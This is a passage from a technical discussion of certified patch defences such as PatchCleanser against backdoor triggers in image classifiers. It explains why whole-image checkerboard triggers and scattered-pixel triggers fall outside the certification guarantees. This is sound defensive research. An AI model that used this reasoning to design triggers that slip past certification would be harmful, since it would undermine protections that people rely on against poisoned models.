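*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied PatchCleanser to images with four kinds of trigger and found certified accuracy close to 0%. It attributes this to triggers that were large or spread across the image. Another reason may be that the test seems to have tried to certify images that already contained the trigger. An image with even a tiny trigger would fail such a test if the trigger worked, because masks that miss the trigger leave the wrong label in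 place.

None of these guarantees cover a trigger that spans the whole image. Although its detail is only one pixel wide, the faint checkerboard from the earlier backdoor experiments changes every window, and only a mask as large as the image could hide it.

A trigger of very few pixels can also fall outside the guarantee if the pixels are far apart. The nine scattered pixels in *TrojanZoo* could affect at most 81 of the 676 BagNet windows, but those windows would not form one compact block. PatchCleanser could treat the pixels as nine separate patches, but it would then certify an image only if the classifier labelled it correctly under every combination of 18 masks.
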